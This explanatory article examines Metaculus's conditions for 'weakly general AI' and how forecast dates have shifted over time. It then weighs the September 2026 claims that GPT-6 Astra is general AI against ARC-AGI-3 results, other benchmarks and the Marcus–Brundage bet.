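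If the conditions are read literally, a model that can do university mathematics could fail because its training data contains too many exams. A developer could remove the exams and train a new model, but this would be very expensive and bring no commercial benefit. Some copies of the conditions omit the limit on exams, and Anthony and his two experts might decide to ignore it.

### Twenty-four rooms

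*Montezuma's Revenge*, released in 1984, sends an explorer through the rooms of an underground pyramid full of ladders, ropes, keys and rolling skulls. Programs that learn games by trial and error do more of whatever earns points, but this game gives no points until the player has fetched a key from the far side of the first room. Suppose that this takes 15 correct decisions in a row, each with four options. Random play would then succeed once in

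4¹⁵ ≈ 1.07 billion

attempts. A person sees a key and a locked door and knows what to try. DeepMind's 2015 program, which learned dozens of Atari games from the screen, scored zero on this one.

Forecasters nevertheless expected AI to solve the game soon. Anthony (2017) asked them about it separately in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?*, and their estimate when forecasting closed in August 2018 was June 2019.

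Specialised programs can now find all 24 rooms, though usually not within 100 hours. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares two such programs, Go-Explore and TopoExplore, over 50 runs each. Go-Explore keeps a record of places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. It found the last room in 62% of its runs, after a median of 42 million frames, or about 194 hours at 60 frames per second. TopoExplore also favours unvisited areas surrounded by visited ones. It found the fifth room sooner than Go-Explore, but it reached the last room in 60% of its runs, after a median of about 199 hours. The best-known version of Go-Explore returns to earlier places by reloading a saved game, which the standard controls don't allow.

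*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, a program that makes exploration easier by planning in longer steps. Wayfarer learns skills such as crossing a room, then chooses among those skills and single button presses. If each skill replaces five of the 15 decisions above, random choices among four skills reach the key once in 4³, or 64, attempts. Among programs that learn from one game at a time, Wayfarer has the best results on a set of ten hard Atari games, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is among the games where it gained most. However, neither Wayfarer nor Go-Explore can hold a conversation.

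Conversational systems have the opposite problem. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an informal trial of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen. Operator played a game that the tester had made with Claude, which was much simpler than Montezuma's Revenge. It recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool, but it couldn't see that it was climbing the ladder, so it kept moving sideways and falling off. It finished after the tester told it to keep pressing "up". The tester concluded that Operator satisfied the Montezuma condition "per its original intention". This goes too far, because the tester had simplified the game and then supplied the information that Operator lacked.

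No developer of a leading general model seems to have published an attempt at all 24 rooms. Newer agents have far better vision than Operator did, so we can't infer much about whether they could do it from the lack of a published result. Contamination might even help them, since many language models have probably been trained on maps and walkthroughs of the pyramid. The question limits SAT exams in the training data but doesn't mention walkthroughs. A model could follow a memorised route without having to explore.

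### A silver medal that nobody awards

The Turing test condition refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that ended in 2019 without awarding silver. Because judges in past contests had asked programs to solve Winograd schemas, Metaculus's administrators infer that the silver test should be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges.

Even the old pass mark is uncertain. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* gives it as half of the four judges, but a judge from an earlier final, writing in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who’s there?*, gives it as three out of four. A perfect imitator would win silver 69% of the time if it had to fool two judges. If it had to fool three, its chance would be

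(4 + 1)/16 = 5/16,

or 31%. The word "reliably" therefore can't mean winning medal after medal. A perfect imitator would win three contests in a row about 32% of the time under the easier rule and 3% of the time under the harder one.

Mollick counts this condition as met because GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games against people in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests. Under the administrators' reading, it isn't met, since the interrogators were students and paid online workers who mostly made small talk. In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize* called this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, and a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. Metaculus forecasters at the time gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by July 2024. The post described that outcome as hard to imagine, and no system met all four by then.

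Metaculus has also tried to forecast the silver test separately. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened two years after the final contest. Five people made forecasts, and about a month later Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", presumably because there was no longer a prize to win. On another question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. That question had closed by December 2024 but had not been resolved. No resolution seems to be public, although 2026 is nearly over.

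### What "unified" rules out

If the question didn't require a "unified" system, a developer could connect a chatbot, an exam solver and Go-Explore to a switch that sends each task to the right program. Each program would pass its own test, but the combination would be no more general than the separate programs. Metaculus therefore requires enough integration that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays. This requirement is meant to exclude collections of specialised programs, not to add a test of introspection.

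Mollick's three passes came from three different models. Newer models can probably do everything that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could, so a single model might well achieve all three passes, but somebody would have to test it.

It is less clear how "unified" applies to an agent that writes its own software. Suppose an agent that can chat and do mathematics reads about Go-Explore, programs a copy and runs it until it has found all 24 rooms. A strict panel could object that the copy learned the game and the agent didn't, while a lenient one could reply that an engineer who solves a problem by writing a program has still solved it. The requirement also allows a developer to train one model on exactly these four tasks. Such a model would count as unified but could be as narrow as Crammer, the machine that trained on every past exam paper.

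### The slowest condition sets the date

A system meets a joint condition only when it meets the last part of it. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which one system could first pass each of the four tests, the date that counts is

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

This makes the joint date later than most people expect. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by the end of 2027 a system will have a 70% chance of passing the Turing test, 99% for the Winograd schemas, 95% for the SAT and 75% for the game. Each is more likely than not. If the four are independent, however, the chance of all of them is

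0.70 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.49,

so the forecaster's median for the whole list falls after 2027. In reality the four are probably related, because a better model does better at most things. The chance of passing them all would then be higher, but it could never exceed the 70% for the Turing test.

The joint date also depends on whether anyone bothers to run the tests. Imagine a forecaster in July 2026 who was certain that existing systems could already meet every condition, and who saw a 45% chance each year that somebody would demonstrate it. The chance that nobody had done so after t years would be 0.55ᵗ, which falls to one half after

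t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.55 ≈ 1.16 years,

or about 14 months. This forecaster's median would be September 2027, the same month as the actual median at the time, even though the forecaster expected no further progress in AI at all.

Forecasters apparently didn't see Montezuma's Revenge on its own as the main source of delay. In Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), they predict when an AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes, a far tighter limit than the 100 hours allowed in the question on weakly general AI. In late 2025 their estimate was 29 April 2026, about 18 months before the median for weakly general AI. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of forecasters differ and only 62 people answered the question about the game. More likely sources of delay are the Turing test, the requirement that one system meet every condition, and the lack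 of anyone with a reason to try.

### From 2050 to 2027

The median forecast has changed a lot since 2020. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* covers the first three years, during which the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747. The Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted the article on 18 July 2023. Later medians come from copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

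| Time of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | The Decoder |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Anthony |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Metaculus |

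The median forecast moved from 2042 to 2026 as language models improved rapidly, which is probably why it moved, according to The Decoder. The next shift is harder to explain by ability alone. During 2025 the models kept improving and GPT-4.5 beat people in three-party Turing tests, yet the median slipped from some time in 2026 to October 2027. Forecasters who expected models to pass the remaining tests incidentally had to keep postponing the date when nobody ran those tests. January 2026, the median forecast in 2023, passed without the question being resolved.

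The July 2026 forecast probably predates GPT-6 Astra, and no later forecast seems to be available. It gave a 25% chance of a date before 23 September 2026, which has also passed, and a 25% chance of a date after 1 November 2029.

### The stronger question

Metaculus has a second question, which drops the word "weakly" and concerns when the first general AI system will appear. Its tasks must be possible for at least some people, whereas the weaker question describes its tasks as easy for a typical graduate. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces most of the second question's conditions. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send images and audio as well as text. Passing once is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

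The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a model car from written instructions, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, a kit for adult hobbyists. The other two conditions are an average score of at least 90% on the MMLU benchmark and a score of at least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises. For APPS, only the first attempt counts, and the program must pass every test.

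MMLU and APPS are old tests, and leading models scored in the high 80s on MMLU by 2023. The model car task is unlike anything in the weaker question. A system could do every desk job in an office and still fail this task because no available robot had dexterous enough hands. Anyone who defines general AI by mental ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, would consider that result a false negative, but someone who counts physical work would not.

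The median forecast for this question was October 2031 in July 2023, June 2033 in late October 2025 and April 2033 in February 2026. By July 2026 it was 8 November 2030, almost two and a half years earlier than the February forecast, while the median for weakly general AI hardly moved between October 2025 and July 2026.

The gap of about three years between the two medians may reflect little more than the time needed to build better robot hands, since one of the tests for full general AI involves assembling a toy car. It is therefore not a reliable estimate of the time needed to turn a weak general AI into a full one. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, and the median answer is 28.1. Counted from September 2027, this gives January 2030, ten months before the date for the first general AI system. Medians from different questions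 don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the one on superintelligence. But a superintelligence that arrives before general AI makes sense only if "general AI" means passing a particular list of tests.

### Dates quoted without their conditions

Few people who quote these dates explain the conditions a system must meet. The Decoder's headline refers to "human-like AI". The article mentions the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it also says the system should be able to do all the tasks that a typical graduate can do easily, while the question requires only four such tasks. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, wondered whether the forecasts might be a "fire alarm" for AGI. The post links to both questions and explains that the dates refer to public announcements, but it doesn't list the conditions. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*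 includes the Metaculus community's 50% by 2033 in a table of "AGI timelines" with predictions by Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, although the Metaculus question requires assembling a model car and their predictions don't.

Metaculus's own wording encourages this. One web address it has used for the weaker question contains the words "artificial general intelligence", and even "weakly general AI" suggests much more than four short tests. Some people who read the conditions misremember them. The person who tested Operator described the Turing test as two hours long, which is the stronger question's rule, and Blockchain.News reported the 75th percentile on the SAT as a score of 75%. Some forecasters may also be predicting general AI as they imagine it, and we can't tell how many from the median.

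A written list of conditions protects bettors from later changes to the standard. People may raise the standard once a machine meets it. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, called this the "AI effect": people use "AI" to mean whatever computers can't do yet. In 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused the AI critic Gary Marcus of something similar. Marcus had helped develop the AGI Score but then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which Forrester thought looked more like superintelligence. People can also lower the standard. The tester of Operator thought that AI had met the weaker question's conditions "in spirit" since 2020, although no model could have passed the Turing test or the SAT condition then.

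The protection isn't complete, because somebody still has to interpret the list. The administrators decided what a silver test means after the contest ended, and a panel may still have to decide whether the ten-exam limit counts. But these disputes are much narrower than an argument over what intelligence is, and people can see exactly what they disagree about.

Because the conditions are fixed, any mistakes in them also remain. *Montezuma's Revenge* was a sensible choice in 2020 because it was famously hard for programs that learned other games easily. Nearly seven years later, it may be delaying the question's resolution mainly because no laboratory gains anything by playing it. All four tasks are also short, so a system that passed them might still be unable to do a week of office work. The conditions are a reasonable basis for a bet but a poor definition of general AI, and anyone who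 quotes the forecast date should also state the conditions.

The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* borrowed its theme from the Metaculus question but replaced the conditions with agreement among industry experts. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the word "unified", though the experts didn't have to consider either. Another wanted to bet but declined because they thought industry experts were biased.

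## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is general AI

In September 2026, two executives announced the arrival of general AI, or something close to it, without naming a test that a system had to pass. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. When reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whether the model could mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*, "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team."

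### An era and an arrival

Brockman made a weaker claim than Huang. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that "we're into the AGI era now", but he left open whether the model that crosses most people's threshold would be the previous one, Astra or the next one. Android Authority reports that he personally thinks "we're there", though OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI. OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't claim that the model is AGI either.

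Bauschard (*Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, 2026) takes Brockman to be making a claim about history rather than reporting that Astra passed a test. On this reading, Astra may have begun an era, as the first smartphone did even though it lacked many features of today's phones. The reading is sensible, but it makes Brockman's claim very hard to refute, because the claim covers three models and people can judge it only in retrospect.

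Huang's claim is definite, but he didn't define AGI. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counts two earlier times that Huang declared AGI had arrived. In March he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, a condition he left out in September. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this was "a hypothetical" until somebody saw it happen.

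When a claim comes without a test, people have little to judge it by except the credibility of the person making it. Huang sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised more of them in the same announcement. It also reports that OpenAI's own chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns that day.

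### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, tried to supply the missing tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026. It compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's paper. The society concedes at the start that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

Astra had been tested directly on some modern benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. For the Turing test, the Society relied on results from earlier GPT models. That inference is less reliable than it looks, because a newer model doesn't necessarily seem more human. GPT-5's win rate in three-party games was lower than GPT-4.5's, though GPT-5's games were longer.

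The Society also relied on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Large neural networks may pass this test too easily, because their developers can seldom trace a particular output back to the design, whether it is a good poem or a silly mistake.

Another proposal is the "coffee test", in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says people often attribute it to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines must be able to do the jobs that people are paid to do. Nobody seems to have published a result for Astra on either test, and Astra would need a robot to attempt the coffee test. Anyone who says that general AI has arrived is therefore claiming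 more than has been tested, though the lack of results doesn't mean that Astra has failed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 gives the strongest direct evidence for Astra's generality. The foundation behind it, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the benchmark tests learning. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

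ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. It had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in its better setup, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The baseline is fairly demanding because it excludes everyone who gave up on a level.

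ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. Astra also invented its own shorthand for the games. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning to lengthen one mechanism and then shorten another.

### Why Astra has two scores

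Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only its own notes between requests. With an adapter for OpenAI's models, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long sessions to fit within the amount of text the model can process at once.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With adapter |
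|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The lowest score with the adapter is far above the highest without it, so the difference comes mainly from what the model can remember rather than how long it thinks. Without the adapter, the model is like a chess player who forgets her plan after every move and has to rely on a notepad. In games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter also cut the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) by about half.

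The standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The score with the adapter shows what the product can do. OpenAI explained its two settings in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and says they match real use and don't specifically target the benchmark. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since the human players also remembered what they had been thinking.

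Comparing scores with the adapter to scores without it is a common mistake. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by The Next Web, acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. So no model has yet done what ARC Prize expects of an AGI, though the gap is closing quickly.

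Even a perfect score on both setups would not prove that Astra is general AI. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI had been achieved, so this caveat was not a response to Astra's results. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while a new employee often has to work out what the boss wants and whether it is a good idea. Mastering many small games is also much less than acquiring "any skill".

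ARC Prize now wants to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the systems that succeed it. Few educated adults could do well at either. The foundation designs each new benchmark to find the gap that remains between AI and people, but a benchmark of these abilities could instead measure the gap between ordinary people and the best researchers.

### Prime numbers and paid projects

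Almost nobody could achieve Astra's results in mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes by improving a term that nobody had managed to change for more than 80 years.

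Its results on paid work are much weaker. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was published. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

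| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | about 21% |

These percentages aren't on a common scale, but the pattern fits the explanation in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026). Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and somebody can check the answer, but still often fails when the work is long and the goals are vague.

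Reliability is one problem with the claim. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. A mathematician can tolerate many failed attempts because one correct proof is enough, but a client who orders a finished design wants the first delivery to be right.

A score of 21% counts against the claim more under some definitions of AGI than others. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and both 21% and 41.3% fall short of "most", at least for freelance projects. The score is less damaging if the standard is an ordinary educated adult, because the index compares Astra with a professional in each field. An accountant who had to design a building, edit a film and write a computer game might do worse than Astra.

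The size of Astra's advance also depends on the benchmark. On the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that OpenAI published at launch, Astra scored 61.2, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra general AI because of its broad benchmark scores should explain why Claude Fable 5.1, which scored higher on this index, didn't qualify too.

### One model or a whole laboratory

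Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, so the solution does not show that Huang was right about Astra. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check and verified it.

The AGI Society points out that one system can't necessarily do everything that several systems have done. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, but scored 7.8% on games that members of the public can learn. When Sol found the proof, OpenAI had no single system that combined that achievement with Astra's game-playing.

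Critics of the claim also make the mistake of citing evidence that is mostly about other models. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran so badly that it lost $62,000 in its first four months, after falling behind on the rent and approving leave too readily. Astra was a week old when the article appeared, so it can't have caused most of those losses.

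Counting all of a laboratory's systems is fair if the question is how much research the laboratory can automate. But a claim that one model is general needs evidence from that model, which is why Metaculus requires a single "unified" system to pass its four tests. Internal models are also harder for outsiders to judge, because outsiders can check a published proof but can't find out what the model does badly.

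### The case that it was already here

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that machines already had human-level intelligence. Their view is most persuasive if we judge machines as we judge people. We still consider a historian intelligent if she can't do physics, gets lost easily and sometimes misremembers a date. A model that can discuss almost any subject, write software and solve new problems has a wider range than any individual, even if its mistakes are strange.

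Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates the arrival of general AI even earlier, to when machines began to master language. He told Musser that predicting the next word of any text takes so much knowledge of the world that a system that does it well can take on an open-ended range of tasks. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it to brain damage can still play chess and do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such separation. If he is right, Astra is certainly general AI, but September 2026 is an arbitrary date for announcing that general AI has arrived.

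Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject this kind of argument. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*, they say its supporters confuse performance on individual, often well-known tasks with intelligence as a whole. This is a good objection to using exam results as evidence, since a model may have seen thousands of similar exams. It is weaker against the new bound on prime gaps, which no training text contained, or against games whose rules the model had to discover.

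A better objection is that Astra may not learn as people do. An employee is better at a job after a year than on the first day. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues, and nobody seems to have published a score for Astra. In OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes during a long project and search its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system remembers by changing its parameters or by writing things down, as long as it learns and adapts to its user. He's right that the mechanism doesn't matter in itself, but someone still has to show that Astra with a year of notes can do a job as well as a person with a year of experience.

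Two early advocates of AGI set still higher standards. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from much less than the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. That comparison is an odd reason to deny that Astra is general AI, since a machine that could do whatever a leading AI researcher can do would be well above the level of an ordinary adult.

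### Ten tasks for a sceptic

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus had a written alternative in a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about whether AI systems would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if they can, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if they can't.

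Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, divide the tasks into three levels.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
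| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that software can check |

The bet's rules avoid several problems with the Metaculus question. Judges can count a task as feasible even if no company has attempted it, as long as it would take at most about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A system may be partly tailored to each task, but ten completely separate programs don't qualify. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

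The pass mark is very high, however. A machine that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete only six tasks, so it would need two of the four that stretch the most proficient people. Even the obituaries have to match those in *The New York Times*. The easiest of the top four is probably the conversion of proofs, which Astra did for Navier–Stokes. But the bet requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeded with 97% of papers would pass only

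0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54,

or 54% of the time.

Forrester's complaint that Marcus moved the goalposts is therefore only partly fair. Several of the tasks go well beyond ordinary general ability, but the bet is older than the AGI Score and came 20 months before Astra.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. They didn't agree that a system that succeeds on fewer must be narrow, and most people who would count as generally intelligent couldn't do eight. The bet is therefore a good way to confirm that general AI has arrived, but failing it is weak evidence against generality. Roytburg's article obscures this limit by presenting the tasks as things a well-educated adult can do, even though one of them is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

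No panel has ruled on Astra, and the bet has another year to run. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem, quotes Marcus calling the model "pretty impressive" and saying he feels vindicated that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had promoted for years.

### Whether arrival needs a date

Some people think it's a mistake to look for the moment of arrival. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, expects general AI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find the turning point even afterwards, according to 吴. Brockman, who once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, now calls AGI "blurry" and told Fortune (2026) that it had come in bits and pieces.

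There is a strong case against naming a single date for the arrival of general AI. Machines surpassed people at recalling facts long before they could operate a computer well, so any date has to be based on one ability or an arbitrary combination of abilities. Goertzel makes a related point, calling the human level "an arbitrary point" that machines will pass on their way to something greater.

Even if the boundary of general AI is blurred, some claims about when it arrived are better than others. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but a five-year-old clearly isn't an adult, and the law sets an age because it needs a cutoff. Similarly, people who reject an exact date for general AI can still say that GPT-2 was too early. If they also say that the AGI era has begun, as Brockman does, they should explain what would have shown that it hadn't.

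Huxiu argues that the dispute would have ended if a machine had really achieved general AI. This doesn't follow, because people who define AGI by economic output and people who define it by efficient learning would disagree about many machines, including some far more capable than Astra.

### What a declaration changes

Announcing AGI could once have had a legal effect on OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which is why the two companies reportedly tied the term to $100 billion in profits. A clause like that gives one side a reason to announce AGI early and the other a reason to deny it. According to Huxiu, the agreement now uses fixed time limits instead of an AGI trigger. When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the word was no longer tied to the Microsoft deal and had become more of a concept about the company's mission. He may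 have been able to speak so casually because the trigger had been removed.

Investors didn't react as if general AI had arrived. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, which supplies OpenAI with computing power, rose 15%. Luria thought OpenAI's partners had gained because OpenAI had the leading model again, which has little to do with whether the model is general AI.

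Halperin prefers to look at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If people expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, these rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth, so growth of 10% a year would push them to around 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. Real rates are a useful check on predictions of explosive growth, but they can't show whether general AI exists, because a machine could match an educated adult and still be too expensive or unreliable to transform the economy, and investors could also be wrong.

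A narrower threshold affected how OpenAI released Astra much more than the word "AGI" did. OpenAI's safety rules include a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for extra safety tests after realising the model might reach this level, and then limited access to its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.
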